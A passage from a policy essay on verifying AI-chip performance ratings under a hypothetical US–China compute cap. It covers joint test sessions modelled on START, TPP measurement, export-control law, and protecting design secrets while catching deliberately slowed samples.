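*Ascend-SpMM* (2026) reports a larger jump on sparse matrices, tables made up mostly of zeros. Its new program ran on average 12.7 to 20.6 times as fast as the best earlier Ascend program for each of 820 matrices, largely because it had both kinds of core fetch data at the same time. Chips like these handle sparse matrices poorly, and such matrices are only a small part of ordinary AI training, so a twentyfold gain on a language model is unlikely. But a negotiator who put sparse matrices on the test list in 2025 would have measured only a small fraction of the speed the chip could reach a year later.

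Test results also depend on the framework, the software in which engineers write their models. *AcOrch* (2026) cites benchmarks in which Ascend chips run faster under Huawei's own framework, MindSpore, than under PyTorch, which most of the world uses. *MindVL* (2025) warns that simply adapting Nvidia software to Ascend reduces performance. American testers who brought their usual programs to a session in Shenzhen would probably get low scores, and Huawei would have no reason to complain.

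Nvidia has also reported speed gains after a chip's release. In April 2023 it said that software alone had made its H100 up to 54 percent faster on a public set of AI benchmarks than at its debut the previous September. This is Nvidia's own claim, but other companies can inspect the code behind such entries.

Suppose the two states rated chips by their measured speed on the day of the session. An Nvidia chip and a Huawei chip could both reach 850 with good software. Nvidia's software is mature, so its chip scores 800, while Huawei's scores 500. A year later both run at 850. The Nvidia chip's rating is now 6 percent below its true speed, and the Huawei chip's is 41 percent below. The side with the worse software gains more room under the cap, and either maker could deliberately cause this by holding back a good library until after the session.

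A rating based on peak speed does not have this problem, because software can't push a chip past the peak its circuits and clock allow. It can instead overstate a chip's usable speed, because memory may never let the chip reach its peak. This seems tolerable for a cap, which is meant to limit what a rival could do, so the peak is the better number to count. Measured speeds are then useful as a check, because a single measurement above the declared peak shows that the declaration is false.

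Peak performance can still change if the maker raises the clock or enables spare cores by updating the firmware, the low-level software that controls the chip. A session's record would therefore have to include the exact software versions in use. *AscendGYM* lists them for its own tests, including the driver and firmware versions its chips had on 21 October 2026.

### Tests that outsiders already run

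The United States already requires exporters to have an independent laboratory check some accelerators, for a commercial reason. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lets officials consider licences to export chips like Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, which they would normally have refused before. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200's TPP is about 15,830, according to AMD.

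The exporter declares the chip's TPP, memory capacity, memory bandwidth, link bandwidth and peak power, and must explain any change in the specifications since the chip went on sale. Before each shipment, a laboratory must confirm that every figure except peak power is "at or below" the declared value. The laboratory can test a representative sample instead of every chip, and it chooses the sample itself. It must have its headquarters in the United States, do the work there and have no financial stake in the sale beyond its fee. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time for any reason.

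This is the closest thing to a rating test now in force, and a treaty would also need to check that a chip performs "at or below" its declared figure. But an exporter's incentives differ from those of an owner under a cap, who would want a low number. An exporter loses nothing by declaring a chip slightly faster than it is, provided the number stays under 21,000, and the laboratory will then always find the chip "at or below" that number. The laboratory doesn't need a precise measurement, because an H200 would have to be a third faster than its known peak to break the limit. It would need one under a cap.

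The rule also does not specify whether a laboratory should confirm a theoretical peak by calculation from documents, by timing, or by both. The laboratory gives its certificate to the exporter, who submits it to BIS. Nobody has to publish the certificate, and Chinese buyers have no part in the process. When BIS announced the rule, it said that the testing would verify "performance and security", but everything the rule lists for laboratories to confirm concerns performance.

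On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with American export limits. The regulator was worried that the chips might reveal their location or let someone shut them down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. The regulator could ask Nvidia for documents and get H20s from Chinese customers, but it published no test results.

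In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese regulators had called in Huawei, Cambricon, Alibaba and Baidu, all of which design AI chips, and asked how their products compared with those Nvidia could sell in China. The regulators reportedly concluded that the Chinese chips were as good or better. If the account is right, the regulators judged Nvidia's chips largely on reports from its competitors, who stood to gain customers from a favorable comparison.

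Huawei has since made such a comparison in public. Zhang Dixuan, who runs its Ascend business, said that the Atlas 350 was about 2.8 times as fast as the H20 on 4-bit numbers, according to TrendForce. Tom's Hardware objects that nobody can verify this, because the H20 has no circuits for 4-bit arithmetic. TPP avoids this problem by rating each chip in its best format. The H20 does 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368. The Atlas 350's declared speed of 1,560 trillion 4-bit operations a second gives it a TPP about 2.6 times as high. Zhang's claim was therefore not far off if the declared speed is correct, which only a test could show.

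Commercial laboratories that take chips apart have produced some of the firmest findings with the least help from the makers. TechInsights, a Canadian company, cuts open electronics and sells reports on what is inside. In October 2024 it found a die made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC in an Ascend 910B, although American rules barred TSMC from making such chips for Huawei. A year later it examined several samples of the 910C and again found TSMC silicon, along with memory from South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix.

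TechInsights could work without Huawei's cooperation because it had samples it could destroy. Its findings were about where the parts came from. Testers can also use a microscope to measure the die and count its cores, but not to see which cores the maker has disabled or what clock speed it has set. For a rating, a teardown gives an upper bound on performance and running the chip gives a lower bound, so testers would want several identical samples, some to cut open and the rest to run.

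## Staff, schedule and tests for a joint session on a new chip

No two rival states are known to have tested a new accelerator together, so the session described here is hypothetical. Some of its rules come from START's provisions on exhibitions and test flights and from the joint nuclear tests of 1988, and others rest only on argument. Several of its numbers are only starting points for negotiation.

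Suppose the United States and China have agreed to cap their computing power and to rate each chip by its TPP, in whichever number format gives the highest result. The new chip is Huawei's Ascend 960DT, expected in the first quarter of 2027 according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*. Huawei promises 2,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers and 4,000 trillion on 4-bit numbers. Both give a TPP of 16,000, or about one H100-equivalent. The agreement binds governments, so China is the exhibiting party and the United States is the inspecting party. Huawei supplies the chips and engineers.

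### Which event starts the calendar

The simplest trigger would be the first sale, since a sale has a contract and a date. Huawei could miss it without trying to cheat, because a company that installs chips in its own data centres and rents out the computing time may never sell one. TechRadar's *Huawei just dropped a major AI chip surprise* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a Huawei vice-president, Chen Lin, announced that the Ascend 950DT would arrive on Huawei's own cloud service. TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026) reports that the company planned to start renting out clusters of Ascend 950 chips in China on 30 September.

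A rule triggered by the first installation in a data centre would cover those chips, but it would take effect too late, because a maker could stockpile tens of thousands of chips before installing one. Inspectors who visit data centres could check compliance, and the CFE Treaty had a similar rule, which required notice when a weapon entered service.

The first volume shipment is a better time for the session. Makers could still send a few prototypes to developers without calling in foreign inspectors, and most of the chips would not yet be running. But the rule would have to set a number for "volume" and count shipments between branches of the same company.

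The session therefore requires a state to give notice at least 90 days before the maker delivers its 1,000th chip of a type to anyone, including its own data centres. The 90 days come from START, which required that much warning before the first missile left a newly declared factory, according to the US State Department's *Protocol on Notifications*. The allowance of 1,000 chips resembles START's exemption for a missile's first test flights, but it only postpones the test, and the early chips still count under the cap.

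Until the session ends, chips of the new type count at a provisional rating 25 percent above the declared figure. The provisional rating for the 960DT is 20,000, which would give Huawei a reason to hold the session on time. A maker that had declared less than 80 percent of the true figure would still gain from delay, so the margin grows by ten percentage points for every 30 days that the exhibiting party delays the session. If the inspecting party causes the delay, the declared figure applies instead.

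### A calendar of 56 days

| Day | Step | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | China sends the exact model number, the speed in every number format, memory, link speed, power and firmware version | START's 90-day notice |
| 2 | China sends photographs | START's 48-hour limit for photographs |
| 10 | The United States names its team from a list China has already approved, and Huawei hands over manuals and compilers | START's standing list of inspectors |
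| 35 | Both teams freeze their test programs and exchange copies | Each side needs time to read the other's code |
| 40 | The visitors arrive | START allowed one to three days before an exhibition |
| 42 to 48 | Tests | The longest test takes three days |
| 49 | Both team leaders sign the report | START required a report before the team left the site |
| 56 | The rating takes effect unless either side objects | A week for review at home |
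| 90 | Earliest date for the 1,000th delivery | The trigger rule |

START had a shorter schedule. According to the US State Department text, a state had to exhibit a new variant of a missile between 15 and 30 days after its notice. The inspectors needed only measuring equipment and the declared data, whereas American programmers who have never used a 960DT would need about a month with Huawei's manuals to write code that runs near its top speed.

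If Huawei planned to deliver its 1,000th chip on 31 March 2027, notice would be due on 31 December and the session would open on 11 February. That date falls in China's Spring Festival holiday, so the teams would probably start a week or more later. The schedule has room for this delay, because it leaves 34 days between the rating and the delivery.

The schedule also has to follow the makers' release dates. David Wang, Huawei's deputy chairman, told the company's annual conference that Ascend chips are on a one-year cycle, but chips in the same generation can come out months apart. The 960DT is due in the first quarter of 2027 and its sister chip, the 960PR, in the third, so Huawei alone would need two sessions that year. Nvidia's VR200 (the Rubin GPU) is due in the last quarter of 2026.

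Two sessions a year per maker would be easy to schedule, but the load grows with the other makers, which include AMD, Cambricon, Alibaba and Baidu. If eight companies each released two new chips a year, the two governments would hold 16 sessions, or 160 days of visits at ten days per session. START allowed each side 28 inspections a year and New START 18, so 16 sessions is plausible, but each state would need at least two teams that can work in parallel.

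A yearly forecast would help with staffing. START required one by 1 February, covering planned changes in each side's deployed weapons. Forecasts for chips would be less reliable. The Ascend 960 was originally due in the last quarter of 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined*, and Huawei has since moved the 960DT forward by three quarters. The yearly forecast should therefore be used only for planning, and the 90-day notice should be binding.

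### Where the teams meet

Under START the host chose the exhibition site. For a Huawei chip, the natural choice would be the company's own laboratory, which has the right power supply, cooling and spare parts. But Huawei would control everything in the building, including the network and the electricity the visitors are trying to meter, and it would have to hide its other work.

A laboratory in a neutral country would remove that advantage. But China would have to send its newest accelerator abroad, and the United States would later have to do the same with a chip it does not allow Chinese companies to buy. Liquid-cooled cabinets like the 950DT's are also hard to ship. Neither government is likely to accept this soon.

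The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, with one test in Nevada and one at Semipalatinsk, is the better precedent. China and the United States would each set up one test hall, in a government or university building and not on a chip maker's premises. Each would show only its own chips in its hall, so no new chip would cross a border. The halls would have identical instruments. These could be stored as under START, which let inspectors keep equipment in a secure room at the other side's airport that the two countries' representatives could open only together.

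Keeping the instruments there would also prevent many arguments. Under START, the host examined the visitors' equipment on every trip and could impound anything that might serve another purpose, while the two sides recorded their disagreement in writing. With permanent sets, engineers from both countries would examine each instrument closely only once. They should also store spares, because under START the host could refuse any other method of checking a covered object if the inspectors' own instrument failed.

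Each hall would hold an older chip that both countries can lawfully own, such as Nvidia's H200, and the teams would test it first at every session. If the H200 ran 5 percent slower in one hall than in the other, that would point to a problem with the hall, which the teams could fix before they tested the new chip.

The H200 would also be the right chip to use in a rehearsal. Baker and colleagues list pilot programmes among the things still needed to verify AI agreements. The H200's design figures are public and its software is mature, so if the two teams could not agree on its speed, they would learn before the real session that the procedure was at fault.

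### Who is in the room

START's *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* limited an exhibition team to ten inspectors, or 15 in the treaty's first 165 days, and required at least two of them to speak the host's language. Ten people are enough for a session on a new chip too, but they would need quite different skills.

The American team would have a leader and a deputy, who would deal with the hosts and sign the report. Three programmers would write and run the tests, and at least one of them should have experience with Ascend chips. Two measurement engineers would look after the clocks, power meters and temperature sensors. A packaging specialist would make the identity record, and a data analyst would check the results each night. The tenth member would be a technical interpreter. At least one other member should read Chinese well, since some of the maker's documentation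 may be only in Chinese.

China would provide a similar number of people, about half of them from Huawei. There is a precedent in START for this as well, since the escorts had to include people from the inspected site. Huawei's engineers would operate the machine and run the programs the visitors choose, so that no foreign engineer has a keyboard connected to the chip. START handled cameras in a similar way, as only the host could use one, and it took the pictures the inspectors asked for.

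An operator who wanted a poor result could lower the clock speed or leave another program running in the background. To guard against this, the visitors would see a copy of the operator's screen, and a script agreed beforehand would record the chip's settings before and after each run.

Under START, inspectors could speak to the host's staff only through the official escort. That is tolerable when deciding where to measure a weapon, but it would not work here, because programmers fixing a bug need to talk to each other directly, with an interpreter from each side present.

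| | START exhibition | Chip session |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Visiting team | 10, or 15 in the first 165 days | 10 |
| Speakers of the host's language | At least 2 | At least 2 |
| Time for the inspection | 24 hours, longer if needed to finish | 7 days |
| Time for the report | 4 hours | 1 day |
| Who operates the equipment shown | The host | The maker's engineers |
| Site | The host's choice | A fixed hall in each country |

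Choosing the visitors would be difficult. Under START, a host could reject a proposed inspector only if that person faced criminal charges there, or had a conviction or an expulsion on record. A government that hosts chip engineers will want to reject anyone who works for a competitor. That seems reasonable, and BIS already has a similar rule that laboratories testing H200s bound for China must have no financial stake in the sale. But a large share of the people who know how to get the best out of an accelerator work for companies that make them, so the American team would have to draw on national laboratories and universities, and pay well.

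A neutral laboratory could lend two or three people to keep sealed copies of the frozen programs, run an independent clock and hold a copy of the results. They would not vote on the rating. Laboratories that qualify under the BIS rule are all American, so China could hardly regard them as neutral, and the two governments would need one from a third country. The session could also go ahead without a neutral laboratory, as the 1988 tests did. The laboratory would be most useful in a later dispute over which program the teams ran.

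### What the teams test

On the first day, the packaging specialist records what a data-centre inspector will need to recognise the chip: photographs of both faces with a scale in the picture, the markings, the connectors, the number of memory stacks and the model number the chip reports to software. Huawei's staff take each photograph twice, and each side keeps one, as under START.

START accepted a measured dimension if it was within 3 percent of the declared one. On a package 80 millimetres wide, that would allow an error of 2.4 millimetres. An ordinary calliper is far more accurate, so a tenth of a millimetre is a fairer limit.

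Appearance alone will not always identify a chip. The 950PR and 950DT share a die and differ in their memory, as Lockwood notes in *Ascend 910*, so an inspector who removed the cooler and measured only the die could not tell them apart.

**Peak arithmetic.** The teams spend two days on this test because it sets the chip's rating. Tom's Hardware lists nine number formats for the Ascend 960 generation, at lengths of 32, 16, 8 and 4 bits, including HiF4, Huawei's own 4-bit format. The teams have to test every format because the rating comes from the best one, and a maker could otherwise leave the fastest off the list. Huawei would have to hand over full instructions for its private formats on day 10.

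Each team brings two programs for each format, one that counts operations per cycle inside a core and one that multiplies large matrices on the whole chip. Every program runs ten times on each of eight chips. That is 360 runs per chip, which would take three hours at 30 seconds a run with the chips running in parallel. The rest of the two days is for repairing programs that do not work.

Each team writes its own code because the teams have different incentives. Huawei's engineers know the chip best and, under a cap, have no reason to show it at its fastest. The Americans want the highest speed possible but have had only a month's practice. In 1988 each side likewise brought its own equipment to both explosions. A run counts only if its answers match those from an ordinary processor.

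**Memory and links.** The teams time the chip as it copies large blocks of data to and from its memory, and as it sends data to a neighbouring chip. At Huawei's announced speed of 9.6 trillion bytes a second, the 960DT would read all 288 gigabytes of its memory in 0.03 seconds, so a program has to repeat the copy thousands of times to get a steady figure.

These results help to identify the variant, since the 960PR's memory will supply only a quarter as much data per second, but they do not affect the TPP. The declaration also has to state whether Huawei counts traffic on the chip's links in one direction or both. BIS counts both, so a maker that counted one direction would report half as much for the same hardware.

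**A long training job.** In the last three days, a full cabinet of the new chips trains an openly available AI model on public data, using the same starting point and settings as an earlier run on the reference chips. The teams compare the model's error in the two runs throughout training. If the errors differ by more than the teams agreed beforehand to allow, the new chip or its software is probably calculating something incorrectly. Three days is also long enough to show whether the chip slows down as it heats up.

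The speed of this job should not set the rating, because it depends too much on how good Huawei's software is that month. After the session, a signed record of the job's speed and power on a known chip would give data-centre inspectors at least one reliable reference point for estimating a cluster's output, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved problem.

### What counts as agreement

The two teams will not get identical numbers. The following averages for the 960DT are invented examples. Speeds are in trillions of operations a second.

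| Format | Declared | American program | Huawei program | Gap | Best measured TPP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8-bit | 2,000 | 1,962 | 1,996 | 1.7% | 15,968 |
| 4-bit | 4,000 | 3,890 | 3,970 | 2.0% | 15,880 |

The session borrows START's 3 percent as the largest gap that counts as agreement. If the same program on the same chip varies by about 1 percent from run to run, the average of ten runs is uncertain by about 0.3 percent, and the difference between two such averages by a little under 0.5 percent. A gap of 3 percent would be more than six times as large, so it would have to come from the programs or the settings. More repeats would reduce the random error but would not help find that cause.

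In the table both gaps are under 3 percent and no measurement exceeds the declared figure. The rating is 16,000.

If Huawei had instead declared 1,500 and 3,000, for a TPP of 12,000, and the American program still reached 1,962 on 8-bit numbers, the measured TPP would be 15,696, or 31 percent above the declaration. Huawei's own program might reach only 1,490, and the teams' results would differ by nearly a third. If the answers are correct and the clock is right, the teams could use the higher result rather than average the two, because a chip cannot run faster than its peak.

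Measuring yields in 1988 was harder, because an estimate could be too high as easily as too low and nobody could repeat the explosion. In a joint chip session, the team with the faster program gives it to the other team, which runs it on the same chip with its own clock, and this usually settles the argument. If the two clocks still give different times, the instruments are at fault and the teams go back to the reference chip.

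So the teams use the tolerance only to decide whether to sign or keep working. The rating is the higher of the declared figure and the best valid measurement. If a maker could keep any declared figure within 3 percent of the measured one, it would always declare 3 percent too little, which over a million chips is equivalent to 30,000 extra.

The eight chips will also differ a little. The teams use their average, because a country's total computing power depends on its average chip, not its best one. None of this would expose a chip that Huawei had deliberately slowed before the session, so the teams need to take precautions when they choose the samples.

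### The report and what happens after a dispute

START inspectors and their escorts signed every measurement as soon as they took it, and the signed figures went into the report. The same practice suits a session that produces thousands of timings. At the end of each day, both leaders would sign a summary, and the neutral laboratory would store the raw files.

The final report would contain the identity record, the results in each format, the power and temperature readings, the exact firmware and software versions, and a list of failed tests. Under START, an inspector could add an unresolved question to the report, and the host could add its reply. A chip report needs room for both, because some disagreements will not be settled by day 49.

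Each government gets a full copy in both languages. Data-centre inspectors need only a short extract with the photographs, markings and rating. The two governments should publish the rating, because companies will have to know it and anyone who later buys the chip and measures a higher speed could then point out the error. The timings and programs would stay secret. START similarly barred inspectors from disclosing what they learned on a visit without their own government's consent.

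Either government can object within a week of the report. A joint commission like the one START set up would then have 60 days to accept a figure or order a second session. Until it decides, the highest valid measurement counts, whereas START's throw-weight rule used the owner's figure.

An inspecting party might abuse the chip rule by objecting to every report just to keep its rival's ratings high. It would help to require that each objection rest on a result from the session, with the program attached, and to apply the figure in the signed report if the commission doesn't decide within 60 days.

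A rating also has to survive changes to the chip:

- A new library or compiler does not trigger a retest, since it cannot raise the peak. If anyone, including a private buyer, measures a valid speed above the rating, the commission raises the rating for every chip of that type.
- New firmware that changes the clock speed, the power limit, the number of active cores or the available number formats does trigger one. The owner reports it within five days, which was START's deadline for most changes in declared data, and the teams repeat the arithmetic tests within 30 days.
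- A variant with the same die and different memory gets a one-day session for identity, arithmetic and memory. The 950PR would qualify if the teams had already tested the 950DT.
- A variant whose declared TPP is higher than that of any tested relative gets a full session. The 960PR falls into this group. Huawei now promises 8,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second for it, twice as many as for the 960DT, so its TPP would be 32,000.
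- An owner that wants a lower rating, for instance because it has disabled part of the chip, must give 30 days' notice and accept a full session. START required the same notice from a side that wanted to reduce the number of warheads counted for a missile.

The last case is the most likely to cause a dispute like the one over converted American launch tubes, because a rating can fall only if the change is permanent.

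### What changes for an Nvidia chip

For Nvidia's VR200, China would be the inspecting party and the session would take place in the American hall. The month of preparation could be shorter, because Nvidia's programming tools are public and Chinese engineers have used them for years. Nvidia also sells to customers worldwide, so its deliveries are easier to count than those of a company that puts its chips in its own halls. The trigger should count deliveries rather than departures from the factory, because Nvidia has its chips made in Taiwan.

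The declared data would need more care, because the treaty would have to specify which speed counts. Tom's Hardware lists one 4-bit speed for the VR200 in training and a higher one in inference (running a finished model). The higher figure relies on skipping zeros.

American export law is a bigger obstacle. It can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign engineer as an export, and the VR200 is far above the limits for sales to China. The Commerce Department would have to license the session, and members of Congress would ask why Chinese specialists were getting a week with a chip their companies may not buy. The session's design answers only part of this concern. The visitors would leave with a number and a set of photographs, but they would also have spent days watching how the chip responds to their own programs.

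Nvidia would also have to cooperate. Beijing can probably tell Huawei to send engineers to a test hall. The American government would need to pass a law or make participation a condition of something Nvidia wants, such as an export licence.

China's incentives would be more complicated than those of the United States in the Huawei session. Chinese companies own Nvidia chips too, so a high rating for an older model like the H200 would use up China's own allowance. For the newest chips, which China cannot buy, it would want the highest rating it could get.

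### Would data sheets and a bought chip be enough?

A joint session needs two test halls, dozens of specialists and patient diplomacy to confirm a number that Huawei has already announced. A sceptic could propose that each government instead read the other side's data sheets, buy a few chips on the open market and test them at home, which would be much cheaper. A bought chip is in one respect better evidence than one tested in a joint session, because the maker does not know which buyer will test it. Foreign engineers may also be able to rent an Ascend 950 cluster and measure its speed, since TechNode reports that Huawei was due to offer the clusters outside China from 30 November 2026.

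Data sheets are the weakest part of this proposal, at least for new chips. Within a year, Huawei doubled the 4-bit speed it had promised for the 960PR. If the two governments had copied the 2025 figure into a treaty, they would have rated the chip at 16,000 instead of 32,000, without anyone intending to deceive.

Buying samples avoids that error, but samples of the most important chips arrive late, and some chips never reach the market. Rented chips are available sooner, but the customer sees only what the provider's software reports and cannot put a meter on the power supply or check the clock.

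The best reply to the sceptic is that China would find it much harder to disown a figure that its own engineers had produced alongside the Americans and signed. If an American laboratory bought a 960DT and measured a TPP of 16,000 when China had declared 12,000, China could answer that the sample was unusual, that the laboratory had changed the settings or that it had made up the result. Washington's accusations about Soviet nuclear tests, which rested on its own distant measurements, settled nothing in nine years.

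The sceptic is still right that a large share of chips don't need a joint session. If a chip has been on open sale in both countries for six months, and each side's own tests agree with the declared rating to within 3 percent, the governments could exchange their results by post instead. The H200 would easily meet both conditions. Full sessions would then be for chips that the other side can't buy yet or at all, and for chips whose declared rating it disputes after testing them.

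## Protecting design secrets and catching a rigged sample

A week with the Ascend 960DT would give American engineers many chances to learn how Huawei designed it. Huawei could also slow the samples before the visitors arrived, so that a fast chip got a low rating. The obvious ways to hide a design, such as covering the chip and limiting what visitors can measure, also make a rigged sample harder to detect.

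### What visitors could learn that a buyer could not

Some of a chip's secrets are gone as soon as the maker sells it, because any laboratory can then take it apart.

| Secret | From a purchased chip | From a joint session |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Die layout | Almost all of it, after a teardown | Nothing, if the package stays closed |
| How the circuits behave | Most of it, after months of timing tests | The same facts sooner, for a chip not yet on sale |
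| Firmware | The files, often in encrypted form | Its effect on clock and power settings |
| Compiler methods | The compiler and the programs it produces | Advice from the people who wrote it |
| Factory and suppliers | Usually clear after a teardown | Markings and batch codes on the package |
| Manufacturing quality | Little, from a handful of chips | How much chips in the stock differ, and how many exist |

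Timing tests can reveal details of a chip's design. Suppose a program reads a block of data repeatedly, then does the same with larger and larger blocks. Each read might take 10 billionths of a second while the block fits in the chip's fast memory, and 100 billionths once it no longer fits. The block size at which the time jumps is the size of that memory. Similar programs show how many instructions a core can start at once. A session would collect some of this information anyway, because the rating requires small programs that count operations per cycle.

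Power readings are riskier because a meter that takes millions of readings a second can show the separate steps of a program, and researchers have used such readings to recover secret keys from chips. A rating needs only the average power over a second or so, so the teams could agree to use a slow meter.

A buyer has months to do all this at home but can't ask Huawei's compiler team why a program runs slowly. In the session, American programmers would get a month with the manuals and then a week beside the people who wrote the software. They might learn ways of arranging work on an Ascend chip that would help an American company improve its own products.

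Serial numbers can also reveal production secrets. During the Second World War, Allied statisticians estimated German tank production from the serial numbers on captured tanks. If numbering starts at 1, the best simple estimate of the total is the highest number seen, times (1 + 1/k), minus 1, where k is the number of items in the sample. If the highest serial number among eight chips were 900, the estimated total would be about 1,010. A country under a cap would have to declare its chips anyway, but it would not have to declare how fast its factory was making them.

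### Why Huawei has more to hide

An American team would learn more from a session on a new Huawei chip than a Chinese team would learn from one on a new Nvidia chip. Chinese companies cannot buy Nvidia's newest chips, but customers in many other countries can, and they publish measurements that anyone can read. Huawei sells mostly in China, although laboratories such as TechInsights do get hold of its Ascend chips.

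Huawei also has to worry about evidence of who made the chip, whereas it is public knowledge that TSMC makes Nvidia's. In May 2025 BIS told companies to presume that someone had broken American export rules in producing the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) explains that an advanced Chinese chip probably depends on American software or on factory equipment derived from American technology, so its designer probably needed a licence to send the design to the factory, and the factory needed one to send the finished chips back. These three chips are only examples, and the same presumption would fit the 960DT.

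By that reasoning, a marking that identifies the factory is also evidence against a company. The penalties BIS mentions include fines, loss of export privileges and prison. China would therefore want to cover any factory markings and the batch codes on the memory stacks, whatever Washington promised about how it would use the information.

Huawei also sells few chips abroad, so fewer outsiders can catch a false rating, and secrecy is therefore worth more to Huawei than to makers whose chips are easier to check independently.

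### What American and Chinese law would allow

Under the US rules in BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States has exported it to the country where that person most recently took citizenship or permanent residency. This is called a deemed export. A release can happen in conversation, or when a foreigner inspects an object and the inspection reveals controlled technology. Sharing published information or object code (a program already translated into machine instructions) is not a deemed export. A Chinese engineer who looked at the outside of a VR200 and read a speed off a screen would probably learn nothing that the rules control, but an Nvidia engineer who explained to that visitor how the chip schedules its work might be making an export.

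Even the explanation may not need a licence if the session is held in America. According to eCFR's *Regional stability*, the licence requirements for advanced chips and the technology behind them do not apply to deemed exports, which here means what the visitors see and hear. However, BIS does require a licence before a Chinese national sees technology for making chips with gate-all-around transistors, a newer design in which the part that switches the current wraps around its channel. Anything controlled that the visitors carried or sent home would be an ordinary export. Including Huawei staff in the Chinese team would cause further trouble, because Huawei is on the Entity List of organisations that need special permission to receive American goods and technology. Nvidia's lawyers would want a written ruling from BIS before the first visitor arrived.

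In the Chinese hall, the difficulty would be the guidance on Huawei's chips. General Prohibition 10 forbids people to use, buy, store or transport an item if they know that it is connected with an export violation. BIS made one exception: it will not pursue anyone who obtains such a chip only for technical analysis, such as destructive testing, to find out what an individual chip can do. This fits a bench test of eight chips well, but a three-day training job on a full cabinet tests a system and produces a trained model, so BIS would need to extend the exception in writing to cover it.

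BIS has made exceptions for dealings with Huawei before. Its *Authorization of Certain Items to Entities on the Entity List* recounts how it repeatedly extended a temporary licence, let it expire in August 2020 and replaced it with a more limited authorisation. BIS also exempted work on technical standards, so that companies could develop a standard together without a licence for each exchange. The exemption covers lightly controlled technology and some kinds of encryption and space technology, provided that the standard is or will be published. Two governments might use it to write a common test method, but it would not cover the details of an advanced chip.

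China has comparable rules. Its Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, applies when a Chinese citizen or company gives a controlled item to a foreigner, much like the American rule on deemed exports. The Data Security Law forbids organisations from giving data stored in China to foreign law-enforcement bodies without official approval, which could cover data given to BIS because it enforces export law. The Counter-Espionage Law, which China widened in 2023, covers documents and data that bear on national security, and that wording is vague enough to worry an engineer who records chip timings. START gave its inspectors much of the legal protection that diplomats have, and visiting chip engineers would need the same.

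The two governments have also threatened companies over the same chips. In May 2025 BIS declared that using certain Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" would violate American controls. It later deleted the phrase from its press release but kept the guidance. Export Compliance Daily's *China Threatens Legal Action on Firms Complying With US Guidance* (2025) reports that on 21 May a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry warned that those who went along with such restrictions "must bear corresponding legal responsibilities". A laboratory in a third country could risk American penalties for testing a Huawei chip for the wrong purpose and Chinese penalties for refusing to test it. Both governments would have to exempt the session in writing.

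### What each protection costs the inspectors

The United States already has a rule for admitting foreign inspectors to private buildings, and BIS helps to run it. *Scope and conduct of complementary access*, in the eCFR, covers visits by IAEA inspectors to American sites. An American host team must accompany the inspectors throughout. The team may shroud equipment to protect commercial secrets, and the inspectors normally may not read records on prices, staff, patents or research. If the shrouding keeps the inspectors from getting the information they need, the host team must make every reasonable effort to offer another way to get it. Negotiators should copy that last duty, because each protection for a chip limits what inspectors can check.

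The maker could run the chip in a locked metal box with connections only for power, coolant and data. The box would hide the board and the parts around the chip from visitors, but it would also hide the chip they had come to rate. A host that wanted a poor result could feed the box warm coolant until the chip slowed down. The visitors would need to examine the chip's package before it went in, put their own seals on the lid, and have temperature and power sensors where the pipes and cables enter. Baker and colleagues list tamper-proof server enclosures among the equipment that engineers still have to develop.

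Huawei's engineers would run the visitors' programs, and they would have the code from day 35, a week before testing starts. Firmware that recognised the code could slow the chip down whenever it ran. To guard against this, the visitors could hand over 200 programs instead of 20, draw lots in the hall for which ones to run, and choose the matrix sizes and starting numbers on the day. The host could still examine all 200 for spyware. Drawing lots would not help, though, if the maker slowed down every large matrix multiplication.

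The visitors might prefer to hide their programs, using security features in some accelerators that keep a program's code and data secret even from the machine's owner. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that existing chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state. In this case the state would also be the chip maker's own government. They also note that physical access can often replace technical tools that do not exist yet. Here, putting people in the room would be simpler than relying on the chips' security features.

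The teams could report TPP in steps of 500 and leave the detailed timings out of the report. If they rounded to the nearest step, a chip with a true TPP of 16,240 would count as 16,000, and over a million chips the shortfall would equal about 15,000 H100s. Rounding up would remove this gain, but the owner's chips would then count as slightly more powerful than they are. An information barrier would hide more, but inspectors would lose the differences between individual chips, which are among the best signs that someone has mixed slow samples with normal ones. The visitors could see the exact figures in the hall and take home only the rounded ones, though they might remember the exact ones.

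Under the IAEA rule, inspectors may not remove a document, photograph or sample without the host team's consent. A similar rule for chips that also covered equipment would stop timings from leaving on a memory stick, but it would prevent the visitors from taking their clock home to check it for tampering. The remedy proposed for information barriers would work here too. The visitors could bring several identical clocks and take an unused one home to check.

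A neutral laboratory in a third country could run every test and give both governments only the results. Each government would then depend on the honesty of people it did not choose alone, and would have no colleague at the tests to ask about them. Export law also complicates this option. An advanced American chip needs a licence to go almost anywhere, and Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the requirement also applies to Chinese-owned organisations abroad, so sending a chip to a Chinese company's laboratory in Singapore would still require a licence. The January 2026 rule in the Federal Register (2026) keeps a presumption that BIS will refuse such licences.

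Testing in the United States costs money instead, because chips imported for the tests required under the H200 rule would presumably be subject to a 25 percent tariff, according to *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). For eight chips at the H100's 2025 price, the tariff would come to roughly $60,000. That would be trivial for a treaty, but the tariff on a full shipment would be a real expense for a company.

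### How a maker could make its chip look slow

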